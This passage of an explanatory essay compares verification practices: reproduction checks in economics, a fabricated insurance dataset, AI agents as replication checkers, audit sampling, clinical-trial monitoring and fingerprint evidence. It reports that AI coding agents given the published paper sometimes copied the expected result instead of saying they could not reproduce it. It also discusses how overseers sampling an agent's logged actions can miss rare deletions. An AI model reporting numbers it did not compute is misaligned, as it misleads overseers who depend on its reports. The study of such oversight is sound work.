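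| Xu and Yang | The 251 of those with usable data and code | 94% |

These numbers can't show how much economics improved between Herbert's papers and Brodeur's, because the journals, years and selection method all changed together. The studies also defined success differently. Xu and Yang's system could try up to three times to repair a failed package, and it ignored figures and standard errors. It also matched each published coefficient to the most suitable number anywhere in the program's output, so a few matches may be coincidences.

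Comparing the same journals over time is more informative. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of fully reproducible papers rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the three journals tightened their rules around 2015. They attribute most of the rise to checks before publication, and point out that the *American Journal of Political Science*, which hired an outside institute to run its authors' code, had the highest share, at 84.4%. But that journal also had the highest share before the change, and its lead over the lowest of the three is within the margin of error. In their sample, most of the papers that failed before the new rules had no package. There is therefore strong evidence that journals should require packages. Running the code plausibly adds a further benefit, but this is less certain.

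### Reproducible, robust and replicable

If a stranger runs the wage economist's programs and gets 4.2%, the result is reproducible. If the training still seems to raise wages when the stranger leaves out the highest earners or adjusts for the workers' ages, the result is robust, meaning that it holds under other reasonable choices on the same data. If somebody surveys a different group of workers and finds a similar effect, the result is replicable. The AEA's check covers only reproducibility.

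Brodeur and colleagues also tested robustness by re-analysing results that were originally statistically significant, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The result stayed significant and kept its direction in 72% of 2,695 re-analyses. That share fell to 45% when the teams changed how they measured the outcome, for example by using the logarithm of wages instead of wages. The median re-analysis gave an effect 99% of the published size.

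A failed re-analysis doesn't prove the paper wrong, since the original choice may have been better. But published results bunched just above the threshold for significance and the re-analyses did not, which suggests that authors or journals had favoured results that just passed. Teams with more coding experience also found the results less robust. If teams with that much experience had re-analysed every paper, the overall robustness rate would probably have been lower than 72%.

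The evidence on new data is harder to interpret. When Brodeur's teams added data, such as a more recent wave of the same survey, 87% of the significant results held. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that researchers who reran whole experiments reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Adding another year of a survey is a less demanding test than running a new experiment, and the fields differ too.

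A program can also run without crashing and give the wrong result. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial ones such as broken file paths. In some of the worst cases, the authors had duplicated observations on a large scale or mislabeled who had received the treatment. If the wage economist's cleaning program counts every trained worker twice, it will do so again on the data editor's computer and print the same 4.2%. Only about 30% of the papers came with both raw data and cleaning code, so the teams probably missed some errors.

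Rewriting the program from scratch is a better test because the checker is less likely to repeat the author's mistake. Brodeur's teams did this 23 times in different statistical software and found major differences in 3 cases and minor ones in 10.

### A fabricated dataset that reproduced perfectly

In 2012 Shu, Mazar and three colleagues reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than at the bottom. One of their studies covered 13,488 customers of a car insurance company, who had to report how far their cars had travelled. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom. Customers usually want the insurer to think they drive less, so the higher mileage looked like a sign of honesty.

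Anyone with the data file could have reproduced that number by subtracting each car's earlier odometer reading from the later one and comparing the averages of the two groups. A data editor who did this would have found nothing wrong, even though somebody had invented much of the data.

In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported six new studies in which signing at the top made no difference. They also posted the data from the 2012 paper. A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and took their findings to the blog Data Colada, which published the evidence in 2021.

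Most drivers cover a moderate distance in a year, and a few drive much farther. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common and nobody had driven more than that, which is the pattern a spreadsheet's random number function produces. If the 13,488 customers were spread evenly over ten bands of 5,000 miles, each band would hold about 1,349. The top two held 1,313 and 1,339.

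People also round when they write down a mileage from memory, and many of the earlier readings ended in 000. In the later readings, 17,500 was no more likely than 17,498.

The first car's earlier readings appeared in two fonts, with 6,744 customers in each. Customers whose readings were in one font had near twins in the other, whose readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. Somebody had apparently copied half the customers' records and added a small random number to each reading to hide the copying. Data Colada ran a million simulations, and chance never made the two halves so alike.

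Nobody could tell from the file who had fabricated the data. Dan Ariely was the only author who had been in contact with the insurer, which left Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the company as the possible fabricators. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, and two years later Data Colada's *Clusterfake* questioned another of the paper's experiments.

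Ariely told BuzzFeed News that "science works over time and things fix themselves". In this case the correction took nine years and depended on the authors posting the file. The fabricator had also been careless. Someone who drew the distances from a realistic distribution and rounded a third of them would have left much less to find. Posting data gives strangers a chance to catch a fabricator, but they would probably need the insurer's records to show that a careful fake is false.

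### Data that authors cannot post

Economists often use tax records, medical files or company accounts that they have no right to publish. The AEA still requires these authors to publish their code and document the source of the data. They must also keep the data and code for at least five years and give reasonable help to anyone who tries to replicate the work. Authors generally can't promise data "upon request" if they decide who gets them, because they would then control the evidence needed to check their work. Auditors write directly to a company's bank for a similar reason.

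Authors can instead give a private copy of the data to the data editor or to an outside replicator whom the editor chooses. Readers then have to trust that person's report that the results were reproduced. Outsiders can't download the file and look for other irregularities, such as the use of two fonts.

Sometimes a checker cannot get even a private copy of the data. Xu and Yang describe a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia whose tables contain 35 regression coefficients. Their system reproduced 31 exactly, but the other four depended on survey data that the public package left out because of access restrictions. For such cases they suggest secure remote execution, in which a checker sends code to the computer that holds the data and receives only the results. They also suggest synthetic data, artificial records with the same structure as the real ones. A checker can use these to test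 whether the code runs, but not whether it gives the published numbers.

### AI agents as checkers

Xu and Yang's system usually finished a paper in under ten minutes, and they estimate that doing all 384 papers by hand would have taken years. AI had been a poor checker two years earlier. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, describe a 2024 randomized trial with 103 teams. Of the teams working without AI, 94% reproduced the selected results, compared with 37% of those that had to leave the work to ChatGPT. The human teams found an average of 1.7 major errors, and the AI-led teams found 0.23. The AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

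In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents 221 tasks based on the packages of 54 papers. They had removed the papers' names and blocked web searches. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% and 35.8% on the same measures, partly because it often failed when software was missing or file paths were fixed. All but ten of the tasks used packages that the researchers had already run successfully, so these rates measure the agents' skill rather than the quality of social science.

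In those ten tasks, data or code were missing and the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents recognised this every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test three times with the published paper included, Claude Code got 11 of its 30 attempts wrong, and Codex got 3 wrong. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. An overseer who wants an independent check should therefore keep the published answer away from the agent that runs the code, and compare the numbers separately.

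Agents can also work without the authors' code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) gave agents the data and methods descriptions from 48 papers and had them write the programs themselves. More than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors produced by the strongest models matched the papers' exactly after rounding. A mismatch could mean that the authors made a mistake, that the agent did, or that the paper leaves out a step, and someone still has to find out which.

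In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 packages from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. This figure counts a wrong digit in an appendix the same as an error that overturns a paper, so it can't be compared with Brodeur's figure of one in four. The workflow also tested robustness by removing one unit of data at a time. In 963 of 1,908 articles, one removal changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

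AI checkers now miss far fewer errors than they used to. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of known errors in policy research different models could find. The best result rose from around 30% to 99% in 18 months. False alarms also matter, because a checker that objected to every line would find every error. One website used Claude Opus 5.5 to list 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked an astrophysicist to examine a few of them. The first concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not count it as an error. Durrett concludes that the AI was wrong about many of the listed errors.

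Readers also need a way to check a re-analysis. In autumn 2026 an anonymous author had two AI agents re-analyse papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, with a third agent checking the results, and published a list of alleged problems. Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the anonymous author shared neither data nor code, so nobody could audit the work.

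An overseer can ask for a replication package from any AI agent that analyses data, whether the agent is checking someone else's paper or writing its own report. Preparing one takes an agent very little effort, and the overseer can run the code on a clean computer without rerunning the agent. If the agent collected the data, the overseer should get at least a sample directly from the source, because results from invented data reproduce just as well as results from real data.

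## From checking everything to checking a sample: audits and clinical trials

Victorian auditors were reluctant to admit that they checked only a sample. In 1885 a British judgment made it an auditor's duty to verify every item, "by vouchers or otherwise", before passing it. Pixley's auditing textbook of 1881 called for an examination of all of a company's transactions, and the tenth edition still did in 1910. In practice, auditors probably skipped more than they admitted. They had good reason to keep quiet about it, because several failed audits had led to well-publicised court cases.

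Matthews (2006) drew on interviews, questionnaires, textbooks and trade journals, and found that the old kind of audit remained typical in Britain until the 1960s. The auditor checked entries against supporting documents, checked that clerks had copied figures correctly from one book to another, added up the columns again, and often did part of the client's accounting too. Auditors then came to rely on samples and on testing the client's own controls, which is called the systems approach. If a manager is supposed to approve every invoice before payment, and the auditor finds that the manager does so, the auditor can check fewer invoices.

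According to Matthews, auditors gave up full checking because their clients grew larger and had more professional staff. An auditor who spent two minutes on each voucher would need more than 33,000 hours to check a million vouchers, far longer than Price, Waterhouse spent on the whole of McKesson & Robbins's 1937 audit. Since the 1980s, auditors have concentrated further on risky accounts and on errors large enough to matter, and Matthews links this to commercial pressure.

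### How many items to check

Suppose a company requires a manager to sign every invoice before the company pays it. An auditor wants to know how often staff skip the signature, and will tolerate a rate of up to 5%. If staff skip exactly 5%, a randomly picked invoice has a 95% chance of being signed. The chance that two are both signed is 0.95², and the chance that *n* are all signed is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 invoices, that is 0.0485, or just under 5%.

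An auditor who finds signatures on all 59 invoices in a sample can therefore claim 95% confidence that staff skip the signature on fewer than 5% of invoices. If they skipped it more often than that, a sample with no missing signatures would turn up less than one time in twenty.

In general, if *p* is the tolerable rate of error and *C* is the confidence the auditor wants, the sample must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

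*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. The table gives the smallest whole number of items for several tolerable rates, assuming the auditor finds no errors.

| Tolerable rate of error | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Because the formula doesn't include the size of the company, a sample of 59 works about as well for ten million invoices as for ten thousand. This helps explain why sampling appealed to auditors as their clients grew.

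Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts at six international accounting firms, including the four largest. When these firms test a control, they typically plan for no errors, 90% to 95% confidence and a tolerable error rate of 5% to 10%, which implies samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm's range goes down to 60% confidence, which would mean checking nine items at a tolerable error rate of 10%. Christensen and colleagues suggest the firm may use such low levels in audits that don't include a separate opinion on the company's controls.

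Experts at two firms said that an auditor who finds one unsigned invoice in a sample of 22 can double the sample and accept the control if no more errors appear. This weakens the test slightly. A control that fails 10% of the time has a 9.8% chance of passing a single sample of 22, but about a 12% chance if the auditor allows a second sample after one error. An expert at another firm said its auditors seldom enlarge the sample, because they would probably just find more errors. Instead, they usually change their planned tests of the accounts.

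The formula works only if the auditor is equally likely to pick any invoice. Five of the six firms also allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system or random numbers. There is some evidence that auditors struggle to avoid bias this way, and a bookkeeper who notices that the auditor usually takes invoices from the front of the drawer can put false ones at the back. A spreadsheet can easily draw a random sample instead.

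### Ten forged invoices among ten thousand

An auditor who checks a sample of this size will probably catch widespread carelessness but miss a rare forgery. Suppose somebody has forged ten of a company's 10,000 invoices. Each forged invoice has a 0.59% chance of falling into a random sample of 59, so the chance that the auditor misses all ten is about (1 − 0.0059)¹⁰, or 94%.

According to the formula, the auditor must draw 2,995 invoices to have a 95% chance of including at least one forged invoice. The exact number is about 2,590, because the formula assumes the same invoice can be drawn twice and an auditor never does that. This is still more than a quarter of the file. If only one invoice were forged, the auditor would have to examine 9,500 for the same chance.

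The auditor must also recognise the forgery, so a larger sample would have been little help against McKesson's matching paperwork.

An overseer who reads 59 of an AI agent's 10,000 logged actions faces the same odds. That is enough to learn whether the agent often skips a required test. But if the agent deleted ten files it should have kept, the overseer would probably miss every deletion.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

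Auditors usually care more about the total amount misstated than about the number of false invoices. In monetary unit sampling, they draw individual dollars from the recorded total and examine the invoice or account each dollar belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is therefore fifty times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. Christensen and colleagues found that this was the dominant method for testing the amounts in accounts.

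*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and described it to statisticians in 1963. Stringer was trying to solve a problem with samples that contain no errors. Statisticians normally judge the uncertainty of an estimate by how much the errors in the sample vary, so for these samples they would calculate an uncertainty of zero, as though the auditor had proved the accounts perfect.

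The same work has a made-up example with five accounts that add up to $2,000. Here they are with the dollars numbered in order.

| Account | Recorded amount | Overstatement | Dollars in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $30 | 1–300 |
| B | $800 | $40 | 301–1,100 |
| C | $600 | $60 | 1,101–1,700 |
| D | $200 | $50 | 1,701–1,900 |
| E | $100 | $100 | 1,901–2,000 |

To sample four dollars from a total of $2,000, an auditor takes every 500th dollar, starting from a random number between 1 and 500. Starting at 350, the auditor draws dollars 350, 850, 1,350 and 1,850, which belong to accounts B, B, C and D. The overstatement is 5 cents per dollar in B, 10 cents in C and 25 cents in D. The four draws average (5 + 5 + 10 + 25) / 4 = 11.25 cents, so the auditor estimates a total overstatement of 0.1125 × $2,000 = $225, compared with a true figure of $280.

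The three accounts the auditor examined contain only $150 of errors. Reporting that sum alone would ignore the accounts outside the sample, but an expert told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes make this mistake when the errors look small. Four draws are also far too few for a reliable estimate. If the auditor had started at 450, they would have selected account E, which is entirely false, and estimated $600.

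The formula for sampling invoices also works for sampling dollars. Suppose a company records $10 million of invoices and the auditor will tolerate an overstatement of up to $500,000. If the total is overstated by at least that much, and no invoice is overstated by more than its full amount, then at least 500,000 of the ten million dollars belong to false or inflated invoices. A dollar picked at random has at least a 5% chance of belonging to one of these invoices, so a random sample of 59 dollars has at least a 95% chance of including one that does.

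If the ten forged invoices are for $50,000 each, a sample of 59 dollars will therefore probably find one, while a random sample of 59 invoices probably won't. If they are for $1,000 each, they make up only 0.1% of the money, and the chance of finding one drops back to about 6%. An auditor may accept that, since $10,000 makes little difference to the accounts. The firms in the survey also require or encourage their staff to examine every item larger than the error they would tolerate. Under that rule, auditors would probably have examined the largest of WorldCom's false entries.

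The method is much worse at catching understatement. If a company records a debt of $1 million as $1,000, the debt has only 1,000 chances of being selected. A debt the company left out has no chance of being selected, so auditors still need tracing to find missing debts.

### Checking trial data against medical records

Clinical trials have moved from full checking to samples more recently. The organisation that runs a trial, called the sponsor, relies on doctors at many hospitals to treat patients and report what happens. A monitor working for the sponsor compares the reported data with the original medical records, a form of vouching called source data verification. If a patient's chart gives a blood pressure of 142 and a nurse types 124 into the trial's database, the monitor finds the mistake and has the hospital correct it.

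For a long time, many sponsors checked every figure this way. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this checking accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost. Regulators began to encourage a cheaper, risk-based approach, in which the sponsor decides in advance which data could change the trial's conclusions or put patients in danger, and concentrates on those. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on risk-based monitoring in 2013, and the international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6, adopted a risk-based approach in 2016. Hamidi and colleagues report that only about 20% of companies had reduced their source checking before the COVID-19 pandemic.

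The current version of the guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, explicitly allows sampling. Monitors can check samples of the reported data against the source records, with help from data analysis, and should adjust the sample size if earlier checks suggest poor data. They should still verify the data that the sponsor's plan treats as most critical. They should not conduct the trial at the hospital they are monitoring, which is a form of separation of duties.

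### How much full checking improves the data

Full checking removed some errors in three clinical trials, but there were few to begin with. After the trials had finished, Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, compared more than 3 million data fields from 2,566 patients with the original records and found errors in 0.45% of the fields. The error rate was 0.27% where monitors had checked all of a patient's data during the trial and 0.53% where they had checked only part. At that difference, a monitor would have to check about 370 more fields to prevent one error.

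*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023) compared the older approach with risk-based monitoring across four large trials. The overall error rate was slightly higher with risk-based monitoring (0.40% versus 0.37%), but the rate was lower in the data that mattered most for judging whether the drug worked (0.15% versus 0.28%). It was also lower in major safety data, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody had assigned the two approaches at random, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the result. Still, one would expect this pattern if monitors check the important fields more carefully once they stop checking everything.

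An error rate doesn't show whether the errors affect the trial's conclusions. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compares analyses of the same 533-patient trial with and without full source checking. The monitors found 29 deaths missing from the original data and 13 dates of death that differed, two of them by a year. The main result hardly changed, because the mistakes were spread evenly between the two treatments. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 1.18 both times. National death records gave the same figure without hospital visits.

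The result for tumour response changed much more. The new treatment appeared to multiply the odds of a tumour shrinking by 2.45 before the check and by 1.67 afterwards. Most of the change came from differences in the scans. The monitors found 125 scans that the original data lacked, but missed 35 that it contained. Among scans classified in both datasets, the recorded tumour response differed in about 13.5%.

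Tudur Smith and colleagues concluded that the source checks were expensive and made little difference to the trial's conclusions. That is fair for survival, the trial's main outcome, but the unchecked data noticeably exaggerated tumour response. The researchers suggest a better remedy than source checks, which is to keep track of missing scans and have independent experts read the available scans without knowing which treatment each patient received. The monitors also missed four ineligible patients whom the original data had marked correctly.

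A more recent trial, I-SPY COVID, produced a figure for the cost of this work. It tested drugs for severe COVID-19 in 1,111 patients. Monitors could not visit hospitals during the pandemic, so the organisers tried to prevent errors. Staff filled in a short checklist every day, and at 15 sites software eventually copied laboratory results and medications from the hospital's records. One of the funders later insisted on extensive source checking anyway.

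Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that the checks on 333 patients changed 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%. The checks changed the day of recovery in nine cases and added two side effects to the data, but did not alter any of the trial's conclusions. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 49 hours and $4,900 for every corrected field. Abbasi and colleagues helped run the trial, so they had reason to think well of its design. Its outcomes, death and recovery, were also harder to get wrong than a judgment about a scan.

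Some evidence counts against cutting back on checks. In *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits*, about 40% of the errors in critical data could be found only by going back to the source, although these were just 21 errors and affected 2.1% of the critical data. Hamidi and colleagues looked for studies that measured how many errors monitors miss and found none that gave an absolute figure. Without that figure, a sponsor who cuts back on checking can't say how many serious errors will get through. Full checking is also hard to defend, because nobody knows how accurate it is.

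### Copying errors and invented patients

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) points out that source data verification mainly finds copying errors. In the median trial of the 1,168 it covers, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. But if a doctor invents a blood pressure of 130 and enters it in both the chart and the database, a monitor who compares the two will find no error.

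This happened in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which tested aspirin and another drug on 7,040 patients between 1989 and 1995. One hospital enrolled 438 patients. Most were real people who had had strokes or similar attacks but never received the drugs. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite the case as one in which monitors missed the fabrication on their visits and an analysis of the data from all the hospitals revealed it.

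Such an analysis, called central statistical monitoring, relies on realistic data being hard to invent. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tests. A patient's blood pressure should vary from one visit to the next, and people who make up readings tend to vary them too little. Analysts also look at which digits a hospital's numbers end in, and at whether measurements that normally rise and fall together still do so. They also check for weekend visits in trials that didn't allow them.

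Every test produces a *p*-value, the chance that an honest hospital would differ from the others by at least that much. With hundreds of tests, some small *p*-values will turn up by luck, so analysts combine them into a weighted geometric mean:

*G* = exp(Σ *wⱼ* ln *pⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*).

Here *pⱼ* is the result of test *j*, and the weight *wⱼ* is smaller for tests that largely repeat one another. If a hospital has *p*-values of 0.001, 0.04 and 0.2 with equal weights, *G* is the cube root of their product, which is 0.02. A simulation then estimates how often an honest hospital would have a *G* that low. The final score is the negative base-10 logarithm of that probability, so a score of 1.3 corresponds to a 5% chance and a score of 4 to one in 10,000.

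de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried this on the stroke study. The analysts did not know which hospital had committed the fraud or what it had done. They ran 838 tests on each of the 60 hospitals, and five scored above 1.3. The fraudulent hospital came second, with 4.14. Its patients' pulse and blood pressure hardly varied, and it had reported no minor side effects at all.

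The hospital with the highest score, 5.0, was honest, but its patients were older and sicker than average. There is little reason to suspect the other three, which scored between 1.46 and 1.55, because a 5% threshold should flag about three of 59 honest hospitals by chance. A high score is therefore a reason to visit a hospital and ask questions. In the stroke study, proof came from the blood samples, which turned out to be mixtures from a few people.

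de Viron and colleagues also reran the analysis on earlier versions of the data. The fraudulent hospital crossed the threshold in May 1991, when it had submitted about a quarter of its data. That was 13 months before the study's organisers began a detailed statistical assessment of it. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software, and they had clean, complete data, which nobody has during a trial. One known fraud also can't tell us what share of frauds the method would catch. And because it compares hospitals with one another, it can miss a problem that most of them share, such as the same badly calibrated instrument.

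### What people do when they expect an audit

An audit can also prevent fraud if people know about it in advance. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken chose some villages at random and told them, before building began, that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

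To estimate how much money had gone missing, Olken collected evidence from outside the villages' accounts. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built test roads to estimate how much material is lost in normal construction. He then compared the estimated cost of each road, allowing for those losses, with what the village said it had spent.

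About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. The estimated effect ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the analysis, and some estimates fall just short of statistical significance. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. This suggests that the threat of an audit reduced the losses, since auditors who came after the road was finished could no longer correct anything.

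Almost all the missing money came from false quantities. The villages reported prices accurately, probably because anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but measuring how much gravel is under a road requires drilling. Officials may also have turned to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken allows that officials under scrutiny may instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

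The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were problems like missing receipts or purchases made without proper bids. These rarely prove theft, which may be why nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain.

Olken's experiment gives only limited support for the idea that a small random sample will keep people honest as long as they know any item might be checked. With a 4% chance of an audit, more than a quarter of the money still went missing, though the losses might have been worse without any audits. We also can't tell from the experiment what a 20% chance would have done, and the effect would depend on the penalty.

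### Testing every transaction again

Auditors took up sampling because checking every record by hand was slow and expensive, and software has made it much faster and cheaper. A program can compare all 10,000 of a company's invoices with its orders and delivery notes in minutes, and AI tools can also score every entry by how unusual it looks. The auditor no longer has to worry that forged invoices fell outside the sample. But in June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality, so it is hard to know how much these tools have improved on sampling in practice.

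Suppose a tool flags all ten forged invoices and also, by mistake, 2% of the 9,990 genuine ones. Fewer than 5% of the roughly 210 flagged invoices are forged. If the auditor has time to investigate 59 invoices and picks them at random from the flagged ones, the chance of including at least one forgery is about 97%, compared with 6% for 59 picked from the whole file.

That improvement depends on the forgeries looking unusual. If the forger has copied the amounts, dates and wording of ordinary invoices and supplied matching delivery notes, the tool will flag them no more often than genuine invoices. Each forged invoice then has a 2% chance of being flagged, and the auditor's 59 investigations again have about a 6% chance of including a forged invoice.

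## Forensic science: full documentation of unproven methods

An auditor who samples a company's invoices can estimate how often staff skip a required signature, but can't tell from the sample whether the signature is useful. Forensic laboratories had a more serious version of this problem. For decades, fingerprint examiners kept notes and checked one another's matches, but nobody had properly measured how often they were wrong.

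### A fingerprint comparison, step by step

Suppose a burglar leaves part of a fingerprint, known as a latent print, on a window. Most examiners compare it with a suspect's prints using a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes how the procedure works.

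In the analysis, the examiner studies the latent print, decides whether it is clear enough to use, and marks features such as places where a ridge forks. In the comparison, the examiner puts it beside a known print, from either a suspect or a list of similar prints that a computer found in a database. In the evaluation, the examiner declares an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. A second examiner then verifies the conclusion, though many laboratories verify only identifications.

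The case file holds the marked images, the notes and the second examiner's signature. An outside body accredits the laboratory, which requires its staff to take regular proficiency tests. In court, the examiner describes this procedure and reports the match. An inspector could trace each part of the testimony back to the file.

The inspector could not tell from the file how much similarity is enough. Some examiners required eight or twelve matching features, while others used no fixed number. Experience doesn't settle the question, because examiners seldom learn the true answer in a real case and so can't count their mistakes. The Justice Department nevertheless called fingerprinting "infallible" in 1984. The reasoning was that the method always gives the right answer when applied correctly, so any error must be the examiner's. On that reasoning, the method's own error rate is zero however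 many mistakes examiners make.

### Brandon Mayfield and the second examiner

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, could not identify it, and emailed it to other police agencies. According to Cole, who studies the history of fingerprinting, the FBI examiner Terry Green matched it to Brandon Mayfield, an American whose prints were on file because of a 1984 arrest and his military service.

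Other FBI examiners verified the match, knowing what Green had concluded. The FBI declared "100 percent certainty" although the Spanish police could not confirm the match. Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, spent two weeks in custody. A court-appointed expert also agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then matched the print to another man.

Reviewers blamed the error partly on reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print. Green had marked seven points in the latent print, then reinterpreted five of them to better fit Mayfield's. FBI scientists later found that in more than 90% of identifications, examiners changed their markings after seeing an apparently matching print.

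Knowing someone else's answer can also push an examiner away from a match. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five examiners pairs of prints they had matched in real cases five years earlier, and led them to believe these were the prints from the FBI's famous mistake. Four of the five no longer called them a match. Five people are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the experiment shows that a verifier's agreement may depend partly on what they have heard.

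The FBI now has its examiners document the latent print before they look at any known print. In cases where the FBI sees the greatest risk of error, a second examiner works without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Keeping that conclusion secret does little good if the laboratory verifies only identifications, since the second examiner can guess that the first made an identification. PCAST recommended including other conclusions among those sent for verification, but knew of no laboratory that did so.

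### What the 2009 and 2016 reports found

Criticism of fingerprinting was part of a wider reassessment of forensic science. By 2016, DNA tests had exonerated 342 people, many of them convicted partly on faulty testimony about hair, bullets, bite marks or similar evidence. Congress had already ordered a review, which the National Research Council published in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. As summarised in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018), the review found that many forensic fields had not shown that their approach was valid or their conclusions accurate. It also found that ACE-V did not guard against bias or ensure that two examiners would reach the same conclusion. The council blamed the courts as well, calling them "utterly ineffective" at making forensic scientists test their claims.

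In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else scientists could do to help ensure that forensic evidence is valid. PCAST distinguished two properties that courts had often treated as one. Foundational validity, which corresponds to method validity, means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate low enough for its purpose. Validity as applied means that the examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. An examiner's notes are evidence only of validity as applied.

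| Method | Evidence PCAST found | Foundationally valid in 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Accuracy measured for each step | Yes |
| Fingerprints | Two suitable studies | Yes, with a substantial rate of false matches |
| Matching ammunition to a particular gun | One suitable study, with a false-match rate of 1 in 66 | Not yet |
| Matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe | No suitable studies | No |
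| Bite marks | Few studies, with false-match rates typically above 10% | No, and unlikely to become so |

Bite-mark examiners could not agree on which injuries were bites. In one study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and answered three basic questions about each, including whether it was a human bite mark. At least 90% of them agreed on all three answers for only eight injuries. In a 2010 experiment, researchers used a machine to make bites in live pigs and gave examiners three people's sets of teeth to choose from. When the set that had made the bite was not included, certified examiners still chose one of the three sets 17% of the time.

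A 1984 paper measured bite marks in wax and calculated that the chance of two bites having the same measurements was less than one in six trillion. The calculation assumed, without evidence, that the 12 measurements were unrelated. In 2010, other researchers compared 344 dental casts and found 32 pairs that matched on five teeth, although the model put the chance of finding even one at less than one in a million. The Intercept (2021) reports that bite-mark evidence had led to more than 30 wrongful convictions.

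### Studies with known answers

Researchers measure how often fingerprint examiners are wrong by testing them on pairs of prints, some known to come from the same finger and some from different fingers. They call this a black-box study because they do not ask how the examiner reached each conclusion.

FBI scientists and their collaborators published the first large study of this kind in 2011. They showed 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each, drawn from 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs realistic, they searched a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. Examiners declared six false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 1 in 604.

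Six errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the true rate were 1 in 306, a study of this size would still produce six or fewer errors about 5% of the time. PCAST therefore reported 1 in 306 as an upper bound, meaning that the true rate could reasonably be that high.

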